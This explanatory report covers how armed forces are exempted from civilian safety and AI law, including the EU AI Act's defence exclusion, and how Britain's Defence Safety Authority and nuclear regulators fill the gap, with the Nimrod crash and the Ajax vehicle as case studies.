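# Independent safety regulation of armed forces and treaty limits on weapons development, applied to military AI

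## Why armed forces are exempt from civilian safety law, and what takes its place

Armed forces fly aircraft, run nuclear reactors, store explosives and now use artificial intelligence (AI) under safety rules that differ from those for civilians. A manufacturer whose machine injures a worker can expect an inspection and perhaps a criminal prosecution, but an army may face neither in the same situation, because the legislature left it out of the statute or because the state cannot readily prosecute itself. The main European laws on AI contain a defence exemption, which is a provision that excludes military activity from a law that binds everyone else.

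Two older mechanisms, neither designed with AI in mind, partly fill the gap. Some states have a defence safety regulator, which is separate from those who run the activities it regulates. It sets and enforces safety rules for that country's armed forces, mostly to prevent accidents. States also bind one another through treaties, which mostly restrict the weapons themselves, and some treaties limit what a national weapons programme may build or test.

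### Reasons for the exemption

Secrecy is the most familiar reason for the exemption. An inspector with the right to enter any workplace and publish her findings would learn how a submarine or a missile works. Governments also cite urgency, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a permit. They add that soldiers accept danger as part of the job, and that training without any danger would prepare them badly for war. There is also a legal obstacle, because the state brings prosecutions and in many countries does not prosecute itself.

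In British law, immunity matters more in practice than national security exemptions. The main workplace safety statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, applies to the Ministry of Defence. The defence secretary can claim exemption from some of its requirements in the interests of national security, but ministers rarely do, according to the civilian workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Under Section 48, the Act's general duties bind the Crown (the state as a legal person), but its sections on enforcement notices and criminal offences do not.

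HSE therefore works with substitutes. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 3* (2026), a part of its safety policy reissued that September, lists them. HSE can issue non-statutory notices that call for an improvement or a halt. In place of a prosecution, it can issue a Crown Censure, a formal finding that the evidence offered a realistic prospect of conviction. The ministry expects the senior leader responsible to receive the censure in person. Officers and civil servants can still face prosecution for their own offences, and the ministry can face a corporate manslaughter charge, subject to exceptions for military activities.

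Under the doctrine of combat immunity, people engaged in armed combat are not liable for negligence. In *Smith and others v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the Supreme Court limited the doctrine to actual or imminent armed conflict, excluding earlier planning and preparation. Engineers design and test a weapon long before anyone fights with it, so the urgency of combat seems a poor excuse for a design fault.

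In the United States, sovereign immunity prevents anyone from suing the government without its consent, and in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court barred service members from suing over injuries that arise from their service.

According to HSE's *Ministry of Defence and the armed forces*, British safety law does not apply to military operations abroad or to the bases in Cyprus and Gibraltar, and HSE does not investigate anything that happens outside Great Britain. The *Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991* also allows the government to extend Crown exemptions to a private contractor at designated atomic weapons premises.

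### The exemption in AI law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets EU-wide rules for AI systems. Article 2(3) excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved (quoted from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 2*). So a software company working for an army is exempt too, much like the contractor at the atomic weapons site.

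*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives two reasons for the exclusion. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and military activity is subject to public international law, which the recital describes as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason is narrower than the exclusion. International law governs how a state may fight and requires many states to review the legality of new weapons, but it does much less to protect the army's own crews or a town beside the training range from a faulty program.

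Dual-use systems, which serve both civilian and military ends, complicate the line. Take a program that finds people in aerial footage:

- A firm sells it for mountain rescue and an army later loads it onto a drone. The army's use falls outside the Act.
- The firm sells it for both purposes from the start. The Act applies to the program and the firm must comply, though the army may still use it for defence free of the Act.
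- An army has the program built for itself, then lends it to the police for a search after a flood. The Act applies to that use, and the police must make sure that the program complies.

Even if the code is identical in all three cases, its legal position depends on the purpose for which someone sells or uses it. The European Commission's summary describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military purposes. This is narrower than the article, which also exempts a program designed for mountain rescue once an army uses it.

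Systems made only for war therefore get the least civilian scrutiny. A product that an army buys off the shelf will at least have met any civilian duties the Act imposes, but evidence that a program reliably finds lost hikers is weak support for letting it pick out targets. The Act also covers police work for public security, which Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns is hard to separate from national security in practice. A camera system that screens the crowd at a state visit could plausibly count as either.

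The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, has an AI treaty with an even broader gap. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but a clause quoted by SecurityWeek excludes "matters relating to national defense" from its scope. The European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025), a proposal for an EU decision on the convention, explains that states may also leave out national security activities, but only on the understanding that these still respect international human rights law. It traces the defence clause to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps the organisation out of defence matters, so negotiators had little room to draft it otherwise. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, also quoted by SecurityWeek, said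 the convention's principles were so broad and full of caveats that their enforceability was in doubt.

Both laws also leave out much early research. The AI Act does not cover development before a system reaches the market, and the convention covers research only where testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even without a defence exemption, a military laboratory could do much of its development work before either law applied.

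### The equivalence rule

Where a safety law does not apply to defence, or where forces operate overseas, Britain's Ministry of Defence undertakes to keep its own arrangements that produce results "at least as good" as those British law would require, "so far as is reasonably practicable". This equivalence rule gets its authority from the defence secretary's policy statement on health and safety.

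The Ministry of Defence distinguishes three kinds of departure from a statute. A derogation relaxes a requirement for practical or operational reasons. An exemption is a written authorisation, usually from the defence secretary, to step outside all or part of a law. A disapplication is a provision Parliament has written into the statute itself, stating that a requirement does not apply to defence. If the ministry has no rule of its own to replace a disapplied requirement, its staff must follow the intent of the statute as if it applied. The ministry also checks draft legislation for constraints on military capability and can have an exemption written in before Parliament votes, if the department in charge of the bill agrees.

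The rule is stronger than a bare exemption because it requires the ministry to show that it does as well without the civilian law. But the qualifier "so far as is reasonably practicable" leaves the ministry room to fall short, and a later minister could rewrite the policy. Where Parliament has not legislated on a technology, "at least as good" has no benchmark, and oversight depends on the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's in-house regulator, which has a separate power to write rules where it finds a gap.

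EU law has a similar test for civilian products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties for certain products where other EU law already gives equivalent protection. Article 2(3) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempted defence without this condition.

### Four terms from safety regulation

Requiring outcomes "as good as" civilian ones means deciding how safe is safe enough. Britain requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that those in charge must reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. For example, an army must fit a cheap latch that stops a vehicle hatch from crushing fingers, but need not redesign the vehicle to prevent an occasional bruise. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026) adds a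 second test, that the risk be tolerable, meaning that society would live with it for its benefits and trusts that someone is controlling it properly. A risk can pass the first test and fail the second if it is still too great after every reasonably practicable reduction.

That judgement falls to a duty holder, a named officer or official who is personally answerable for the risk to life in an activity. For example, a commander accepts in writing the responsibility for a helicopter squadron's flying. The ministry uses duty holders only for high-risk activities and has four levels of them, from the person who supervises the work each day up to a senior leader. A duty holder who lacks the money or authority to fix a serious risk must pass it upwards without waiting for a local solution.

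The evidence for the judgement goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. If the safety case for a surveillance drone rested on test flights over an empty range in daylight, it would not support flights over a city at night. The ministry requires its equipment programmes to maintain the safety case for as long as the equipment exists, since a change of use or setting can invalidate the argument.

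Gathering and judging such evidence is called assurance. The ministry organises it in three lines of defence: control by those who do the work, oversight from elsewhere in the organisation, and checks by an independent regulator. On a firing range, for example, the unit checks its own drills, its headquarters audits the unit, and an inspector from the Defence Safety Authority examines both. The people in the first two lines know the work best but also have the most to lose from stopping it, which is the argument for having an independent regulator as well.

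### How a treaty reaches a national programme

A regulator acts under the authority of its own government, while a treaty becomes binding on a state in stages. Signing creates only a weak duty. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, explains that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state is fully bound only once it has ratified the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound, and the treaty has entered into force, which usually requires a minimum number of ratifications.

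The Council of Europe's AI convention has stalled at ratification. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* (Wahl) notes that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Portfolio reports that the legal scholar Mujib Jimoh describes the result as "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far mainly signals support.

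In most legal systems, a treaty between states does not by itself bind a laboratory director, so national legislation is needed to apply it. Treaties vary in how tightly they prescribe that legislation. The AI convention is loose. Under its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), each party may adopt new measures or keep existing ones, including purely administrative ones. The EU stated on ratifying that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. Military work is therefore exempt under both the convention's defence clause and Article 2(3) of the AI Act.

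Arms control treaties can go further by providing for verification, which lets other parties check that a state is meeting its obligations. A state may have to submit declarations, which are formal reports of its facilities, stocks or activities, and inspectors then compare these with what they find on site. Governments also watch from outside with their own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. The methods complement each other, since inspectors who visit only declared sites will miss a secret one, and a satellite may spot a new building without showing what goes on inside it.

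A state can also withdraw from a treaty that allows inspections. Russia joined the European convention for the prevention of torture in 1998, and its withdrawal ends the treaty committee's mandate to monitor places of detention there, as the committee's president, Alan Mitchell, stated in UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture*. Russian authorities had already stopped cooperating with the committee, so its inspectors lost access while they still had a legal right to it.

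A treaty's effect depends as much on what it limits as on how it binds states. A limit on use leaves a state free to build and store a weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not their stockpiling. A limit on possession covers stockpiles, and inspectors can count the weapons that remain. A limit on testing applies earlier, at a stage outsiders may notice. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but design work continued. A limit on development covers the design work itself. It prevents the most but is the hardest to check, because early research on a weapon can look just like research on a defence against it, which many treaties permit.

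Software weakens some of these distinctions. An army can copy a program in minutes, so counting copies proves little. It can also run many tests inside a data centre, where satellites can't detect them.

### Five questions to ask of any overseer

Regulators and treaty bodies differ in law and in scale, but the same five questions expose the strengths and weaknesses of both.

**Who can stop the work?** Under the British rules, ministers have the final say. If duty holders cannot reduce a risk to life to a tolerable level, they must refer it to the defence secretary, and the activity should stop unless there is an "overwhelming" operational need that ministers have endorsed beforehand.

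**Who appoints and pays the overseer?** An official whose career and budget depend on the organisation she inspects has reason to be lenient. A regulator inside a ministry can be separate from the people who run an activity but still answer to the same minister. An international body that relies on money from the states it inspects has a similar problem.

In defence, inspectors with more access tend to have less freedom to publish what they find. An insider with a security clearance may read the test results of a secret weapon but be unable to publish anything about them. An outside inspector may speak freely, but only about the little that the state has shown her.

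An overseer can do its job perfectly and still miss the harm that worries people most if its mandate doesn't cover that harm. Workplace safety law protects staff and others whom the work puts at risk. A targeting program could satisfy that law by never endangering its operators, yet still misidentify civilians in another country. The AI convention covers damage to rights and democracy, but not in matters of national defence.

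A Crown Censure for a breach of safety law carries no fine. The AI convention, once in force, would have a Conference of the Parties to interpret it and follow how states apply it, but that body would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. When a state breaches an arms control treaty, the injured parties can sometimes suspend their own compliance, but they then lose the restraint they had bargained for.

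## British military aviation after the Nimrod crash

Britain's Defence Safety Authority originated in the response to an air crash. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for two years at the defence secretary's request and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. In response, the government created a regulator for military aviation, and later one for the whole of defence.

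### The fire

XV230 was supporting NATO and Afghan troops in Helmand Province. According to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, the crew had two almost simultaneous warnings within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist in another compartment. The aircraft lost pressure within a minute. The pilots sent a mayday and turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

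Enemy forces near the crash site cut the examination short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But with the help of photographs and recovered recording equipment, an RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that a duct carrying very hot air had probably ignited fuel that had collected in a bay beside one of the tanks. British and American accident investigators confirmed the Board's main conclusions.

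In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. He traced the danger to three design decisions: the manufacturer fitted the first hot-air duct in about 1969, the manufacturer's successor added another in about 1979, and a permanent refuelling system followed in about 1989. He thought a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

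The manufacturer, BAE Systems, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is fair about the source of the fuel, which Haddon-Cave identified only as probable, but he had no doubt about what ignited it.

### The safety case

From September 2002, British regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review printed in the London Review of Books.

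Each organisation missed the danger in a different way:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire risk from the hot-air duct. At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.
- QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.
- The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not check BAE's work properly. It went on to class the duct fire as a "tolerable" risk.

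Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to form-filling. The manufacturer knew the aircraft, the customer had to accept its analysis and a third party had to check it, yet the analysis went through almost unexamined.

Haddon-Cave later called this "paper safety". He recommended that the ministry bring safety cases in-house, keep them short and rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of confirming that the aircraft was safe.

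### Cuts and reorganisation

*The Nimrod Review* criticised ten individuals, including two senior officers who had run the ministry's logistics organisation. But Haddon-Cave also put much of the blame on how the ministry had reorganised itself after a 1998 defence review. The review says that the logistics organisation's main goal had become a 20% cut in costs over five years. A team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned in 1998 of low staffing and declining experience, but managers did not pay enough attention to the warning. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that officers had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but that by 2004 those who wanted promotion had to be on top of their budgets.

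Procurement delays also contributed to the crash. If the Nimrod's replacement had arrived on time, XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006. Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". He thought the fundamental problems lay in structure, culture and procedure, not in indifference among the people involved.

### From the review to a regulator

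Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations. The government accepted 80, according to slides by Toy (2014), then head of regulation and certification at the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the new aviation regulator. The MAA started work on 1 April 2010 under an air marshal. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, by the MAA External Audit Panel, compared each recommendation with what the ministry had done by 2012.

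Many of the changes addressed what had gone wrong on the Nimrod. The ministry named duty holders at three levels, with the head of each service at the top, so that specific people would answer for the risk to life. Engineers responsible for airworthiness could take a concern to the regulator, bypassing their chain of command. The MAA took over the rulebook and began auditing squadrons and the organisations that support them.

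The government did not fully adopt two of Haddon-Cave's recommendations. He wanted the MAA to take over the release of aircraft into service, but the government left this with the Navy, Army and RAF. He also wanted the MAA's money and staff ring-fenced. Ministers agreed only in principle and made the MAA compete for funding in the ordinary budget rounds. As of 2012, it had never been fully staffed.

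Five years later, the MAA External Audit Panel (2017) concluded that the MAA had a "very positive impact" on air safety and found that the people it regulated valued the duty holder system. These findings are encouraging but rest heavily on interviews, and people may praise a regulator for reasons other than its effect on accidents.

### How the Defence Safety Authority works

In 2015 the ministry placed the MAA and its other safety regulators under a single Defence Safety Authority. The Authority now has eight regulators, for aviation, land, maritime, nuclear, explosives, fire, medical services and the environment. Its powers come from a charter issued by the defence secretary, who also appoints its Director General and gives them direct access. Because the charter is not an Act of Parliament, a later defence secretary could rewrite it without a vote.

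Under the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 01.1 Regulations*, a rule normally sets the result a unit must achieve and leaves the method open. The regulator publishes a method it will accept, and a unit that prefers another must prove that it works equally well. If a rule hinders military capability, the unit can ask for a temporary waiver or a lasting exemption, supported by evidence that someone has assessed and accepted the risk.

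Inspectors then check whether units comply, concentrating on the riskiest activities. If they find a serious failing, they can issue an improvement notice, which requires the unit to fix it. If an activity is too dangerous to continue in the meantime, they can issue a prohibition notice, which stops it. The Authority can also take a problem to ministers.

The Defence Accident Investigation Branch, which is part of the Authority, investigates accidents to find their causes without assigning blame. When a soldier was injured unloading a heavy machine gun at the Warcop range in Cumbria, the branch identified the gun's high rate of fire as the cause and listed 11 contributory factors. Witnesses are more likely to admit mistakes if investigators are not collecting evidence against them. But this approach may leave nobody accountable. Haddon-Cave, by contrast, wanted a balance between blame and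 a blame-free culture, and publicly criticised people at every level.

The same organisation therefore writes the rules, inspects against them and investigates accidents. In civil aviation, Britain splits these jobs between the Civil Aviation Authority and a separate accident investigation branch. If a defence regulator had overlooked a hazard, investigators from its own organisation would have to report it.

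### How independent it is

Haddon-Cave asked for "thorough independence throughout the regulatory regime", but he mainly meant independence from the people who fly and maintain aircraft. He proposed that the regulator report to a senior official in the Ministry of Defence, and it has stayed inside the ministry since.

The arrangements the Ministry of Defence published in September 2026 rely heavily on one official, the permanent secretary. The Director General carries out the charter on the defence secretary's behalf but "through" the permanent secretary. If part of the ministry objects to a proposed safety regulation, the permanent secretary takes up the dispute and may refer it to ministers. The same official owns the ministry's overall safety risk, chairs its Defence Safety Committee and leads one of the ministry's four areas. A permanent secretary could therefore be the first to judge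 a rule that would cost her own department money. Direct access to the defence secretary matters most in such a case, although the defence secretary is also responsible for the equipment programme.

The Health and Safety Executive is a weak outside check on the Ministry of Defence because it can censure the ministry but not prosecute it. In 2025/26 it issued the ministry with one notice of contravention, a lesser sanction than a censure, because the RAF and the Army had not properly assessed the risk from noise.

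### The Authority's record in 2025/26

The Defence Safety Authority (2026) reported critically on its own ministry in its annual assurance report for the year to March 2026. Its figures for enforcement and for recommendations from accident inquiries moved in opposite directions:

| | Open at start of year | New | Closed | Open at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 35 | 20 | 11 | 44 |
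| Inquiry recommendations | 467 | 51 | 124 | 394 |

The number of open enforcement actions seems to have grown both because inspectors are finding more problems and because units are fixing fewer. The Defence Safety Authority (2025) counted 13 new actions and 19 closures in the previous report; new actions have since risen and closures have fallen. Many of the open cases involve fuel and gas installations, which take a long time to redesign, fund and repair. One improvement notice, concerning the Navy's support ships, has been open since 2021, and notices have limited force if units can leave them unresolved for five years.

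The fall in open recommendations is good news, but it shows only that the ministry completed the paperwork to close some of them. The Defence Safety Authority noted that units struggle to sustain corrective action. The earlier report's closing figures, 39 open enforcement actions and 490 open recommendations, also do not quite match those in the later report, so small changes from year to year mean little.

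The Authority grades its confidence in each organisation as substantial, moderate, limited or unsatisfactory. For safety, five of the eight organisations it graded received "limited", including the Navy, the Army and the ministry's equipment agency. The RAF, the defence science laboratory and the hydrographic office received "moderate". All eight received "limited" for environmental protection. The report's only "substantial" ratings are those that the Oil and Pipelines Agency, which the Authority does not regulate, gave itself. The nuclear organisation's rating is classified.

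Aviation provided the clearest evidence that the Authority can stop work. After the MAA found problems with the operating environment and internal checks in parts of the RAF, it issued a prohibition notice that halted all crewed flying at one unit. It also issued improvement notices at the higher level of an RAF group. The Nimrod's safety advisers lacked the power to stop work, and the Authority used it against a service with one of the better safety ratings.

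Other findings are closer to what went wrong with the Nimrod. The Authority said failures usually happened because units did not apply existing policy, a complaint it had made for three years. It found that people tended to treat committees, internal reports and expressions of confidence as proof that a risk was under control. In the Army, some safety-critical work had become a matter of completing checklists. Qualified staff were so short that some posts were empty and others were filled by people without the right qualifications, so units could comply only on paper.

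The Authority called the Navy's response to serious concerns about the submarine flotilla "first-class". But it found "limited observable collective action" from the Defence Safety Committee, the ministry's most senior safety forum, in response to its previous annual report. The Authority can ground one unit, but it has no comparable power to make the ministry's leaders hire engineers or replace old fuel tanks.

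### The 2026 changes to duty holding

In the same report, published in May 2026, the Authority warned about plans to change duty holding. It argued that the existing arrangements had developed through accidents, investigations and formal inquiries, and that careless changes could weaken the ministry's control over its most serious risks.

The Ministry of Defence brought in its new model on 1 September. A senior leader now counts as a duty holder only for a specific activity to which the ministry has applied the system, and the ministry tells staff not to use the title as a general term for people in charge. The model also places an executive duty holder above the senior duty holder. In 2012 the head of the Navy, Army or RAF was the most senior duty holder. A service chief who is a senior duty holder now answers to the defence secretary through an executive duty holder, but can still go to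 the defence secretary directly in an emergency.

There is a reasonable case for the change. The title of duty holder loses its meaning if every senior leader holds it for everything, and the new model is meant to give responsibility for a risk to people with the authority and money to reduce it. But an extra level also gives people another colleague to blame after an accident, and an activity that nobody has designated has no duty holder. Haddon-Cave found that responsibility for the Nimrod had become so diluted that it was difficult to tell who was accountable for what. The new model is too recent for anyone to know whether it will cause the same problem.

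Funding remains a weak point. In 2025 the Authority complained that the ministry's safety committee lacked the financial powers to achieve much, and hoped that reform would supply them. Under the new model the committee still cannot allocate funds or decide how to reduce a particular risk. Senior leaders and the ministry's executive committee make those decisions, and they must weigh safety against other spending.

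The Authority also criticised how the ministry managed its wider reorganisation. Haddon-Cave had blamed an earlier reorganisation for part of the Nimrod disaster, and such programmes must be assessed for their effects on safety. Officials began this assessment less than a month before the first phase ended, too late to influence the main decisions. The Authority was more positive about the work that followed.

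### Ajax

The Ajax armoured vehicle, which General Dynamics builds in Wales, is a test of whether the Army learned the lessons of Nimrod. Sky News' *Soldiers hospitalised yet again after riding around in army's problem-plagued vehicle* (2025) describes the Ajax family as the Army's first new armoured fighting vehicles in almost three decades. Ajax was due in service in 2017, seven years after the MAA was established and two years after the Defence Safety Authority was.

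The ministry received the first reports of noise and vibration problems in December 2018, according to Janes (2021). Its own defence science laboratory then warned that nobody had independently assured the vehicle's safety, because the ministry was relying on General Dynamics' calculations. Much the same had happened with the Nimrod, where the customer accepted the manufacturer's analysis without testing it. Soldiers continued to operate the vehicles in trials that were not stopped in time to protect them from exposure to harm. A ministry review in December 2021 blamed "a series of failures to act" on concerns from expert advisers and the crews.

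In 2025 the ministry appeared to think the problem was solved. Manx Radio reported that Luke Pollard, the minister responsible for procurement, said the £6.3 billion programme had "left its troubles behind" and declared the vehicle ready for operations. MPs later heard that the head of the Army had told ministers the vehicle was safe, according to an LBC headline.

Within weeks, soldiers on Exercise Titan Storm were vomiting and shaking after riding in Ajax. The Army halted the exercise in November when 33 of them reported symptoms, according to Forces News. *MoD planning 'phased approach' to Ajax restart* (Markson, 2026) reports that the ministry suspended the vehicle for training, then halted all trials in December after vibration injured another soldier. *Ajax probe continues*, in Soldier, lists three inquiries: one by the Defence Accident Investigation Branch, one by the Army's own safety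 investigators and one for ministers.

Pollard (2026) told Parliament on 28 April 2026 that the Army team had found a combination of factors rather than a single cause. The UK Defence Journal reported that noise and vibration had been below the legal limits and that the likely contributors included technical faults such as incorrect track tension. Based on the team's findings, the ministry resumed accepting vehicles from General Dynamics and planned to return them to use in phases. Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly told MPs that crews had not operated or maintained the vehicles within their specification, and that Ajax was safe when used as designed, according to Forces News' *Army blames Ajax safety incident on armoured vehicle not being operated properly*.

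According to the UK Defence Journal, five soldiers were still under medical review when officials gave evidence to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee in March 2026, and the committee said the ministry had not clearly explained how the exercise had exceeded the vehicle's design limits. The committee also objected to expecting soldiers to carry out maintenance checks every time they stop, since in combat they may need to use the vehicle for long periods. The ministry plans a set of improvements, known as Ajax 2, to reduce the noise and vibration.

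The committee's objection matters because a safety case covers a stated use and setting. If Ajax is safe only when its crew can stop and check the tracks, the ministry has much less evidence about its safety in a war than in a well-run exercise. The finding on legal limits may show either that poor maintenance caused the illness or that a vehicle can comply with exposure limits and still make its crew ill.

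The Ajax case suggests that the reforms after Nimrod improved the ministry's ability to stop and investigate more than its ability to heed warnings beforehand. The ministry quickly grounded the vehicles, but only after soldiers had fallen ill. In 2018, the trials continued even though a defence-wide regulator already existed and an expert laboratory had identified the missing independent check.

### The complaint about delay

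Programme managers and commanders have long complained that safety regulation delays equipment that forces need. The Authority's own evidence partly supports this. Duty holders told the 2012 auditors that the MAA's first rules had created a "bow wave" of work and that they now needed a pause. In its 2025/26 report, the Defence Safety Authority noted that the equipment agency had stopped some activity to preserve safety, which reduced military capability. Haddon-Cave was sceptical of long rulebooks, which he thought could make people feel safe while distracting them from the danger.

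The usual reply is that an unsafe system gives an army less capability. Haddon-Cave argued that a safe fleet is also more effective, and the ministry now describes safety as an "enabler" of its work. Ajax supports this to some extent. The vehicle was late before anyone reported vibration, so safety rules cannot explain all of the delay, and the unresolved vibration halted the programme again seven years later. The Authority makes the same argument about new technology. It found that organisations trying to bypass normal procurement and safety checks were accepting equipment that did not comply with the law, and that fixing it in service caused delays and raised costs.

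This reply is less convincing for cheap equipment that changes every few months. A small drone may be obsolete before a conventional safety case is ready, and in a war soldiers are also at risk while they wait for it. The MAA responded with a "sandbox" clearance that let one organisation rapidly test and field new small drones under terms written for it. That organisation's leaders had worked closely with the regulator from the start. Many other units now buying drones have little experience of aviation rules and weak internal checks. Most of the senior aviation duty holders list a mid-air collision among their five greatest risks. Clearing these units' drones faster would require more inspectors, or more trust in units that the MAA says have not yet earned it.

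## Nuclear safety regulators in Britain, Australia and the United States

Britain, Australia and the United States cooperate on nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS partnership, but their military nuclear regulators differ in how independent they are from the armed forces. Britain divides the work between a regulator inside the Ministry of Defence and a civilian one outside it. Australia has created a separate regulator by statute. The US Navy's reactor programme regulates itself, while the American nuclear weapons plants have an outside board that can only give advice.

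### What British nuclear law exempts

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires a licence to install or operate a nuclear reactor on a site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's civilian nuclear regulator, grants these licences with 36 standard conditions, according to the Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator's *How we regulate*, which compares the three countries' systems.

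Much military work falls outside the Act. The ministry and the Office for Nuclear Regulation have a written agreement that lists the exemptions and divides the sites between regulators. It is undated but cites policies from 2014, and newer rules have since replaced some of the regulations it mentions. Three exemptions matter most:

- The Act does not apply where the ministry itself controls the nuclear activity. It does apply where a company controls the activity under contract, even if the company works with the ministry's equipment.
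- A reactor "comprised in a means of transport" needs no licence. The ministry and ONR take this to mean only a completed reactor that is operating or in commissioning inside a submarine.
- The two Atomic Weapons Establishment sites, which produce Britain's nuclear warheads, hold licences, but the licence conditions do not apply where they would affect the design of a nuclear weapon.

The first exemption depends on who controls the work, not on how dangerous the work is. A test reactor needs no licence if the ministry controls it, but the same reactor would need one if a contractor controlled it. Workplace safety law and the radiation regulations apply in either case. The defence secretary can grant exemptions from the radiation regulations, but the ministry has agreed to tell ONR beforehand and let it comment, unless an urgent operation prevents this. Foreign nuclear-powered warships that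 visit Britain have an exemption with no time limit.

The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, one of the eight regulators in the Defence Safety Authority, covers the work that the Act leaves out. To meet the equivalence rule, it keeps its regulations close to ONR's and deviates "only where necessary".

### A submarine reactor's path through the system

A submarine reactor passes between regulators several times in its life. Rolls-Royce manufactures for the submarine programme in Derby, on sites that ONR licenses. BAE Systems builds the submarines at Barrow-in-Furness, where it needs a licence from ONR and an authorisation from the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. Once the reactor is complete and commissioning begins, it counts as part of a means of transport. The licensing requirement then no longer applies, and the defence regulator oversees the reactor's nuclear safety.

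The naval base on the Clyde in Scotland has no licence, because the ministry controls it. At Devonport, in Plymouth, Babcock's dockyard has both a licence and an authorisation. The naval base there has only an authorisation, again because the ministry controls it. One basin inside the dockyard also has only an authorisation, because the reactors there are inside submarines. ONR enforces radiation law in all three parts of the port.

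The defence regulator's permission process resembles ONR's civilian licensing, but it authorises particular posts rather than companies. Under the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's *DSA02-DNSR Defence Nuclear Safety Regulations of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), the holder of such a post, called an "authorisee", receives a certificate listing the activities under their control. The authorisee must meet 36 conditions that follow ONR's as closely as possible. Further conditions cover matters that civilian power stations do not face, such as submarine berths and reactors that move.

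Before a new reactor can operate, the ministry's nuclear propulsion team, which is responsible for the design, must satisfy the regulator. The regulator assesses the safety case and, where necessary, inspects how the team and others have put it into practice. The team may approve the reactor for use by its operators only with the regulator's permission. The regulator can also set hold points, where work must pause until it agrees to the next step, for example before the reactor's first start-up or an increase in power. After that, the authorisee must keep the reactor within its operating rules and review its safety periodically.

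An authorisee who receives a prohibition notice has ten working days to appeal to the head of the regulator, and can then appeal to the Director General of the Defence Safety Authority and finally to the defence secretary. The notice stays in force during the appeals, so the operator cannot keep working by contesting it. But the defence secretary, who makes the final decision, is also responsible for delivering the submarines. A civilian company that contests an ONR notice can take its case to a tribunal.

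### What the civilian regulator may see

ONR has access to military sites, but it has agreed not to seek to influence the design of submarine reactors or nuclear weapons, or how the forces deploy them. It will not ask for information on weapon design unless it bears on radiological safety. When the Navy tests a submarine reactor at power, ONR inspectors will not try to change the types of test, but they may ask for confirmation that the arrangements minimise the risk to the public.

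The restrictions can affect a safety case directly. For example, a dockyard may need to know how a submarine reactor would respond if a crane dropped a load on it, and the ministry may supply the answer without the analysis behind it. If ONR has doubts, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator will assure it that a proper justification exists, and ONR has agreed not to seek more detail. Some of the information comes from the United States, and the treaties under which Britain receives it may limit what the ministry itself can obtain.

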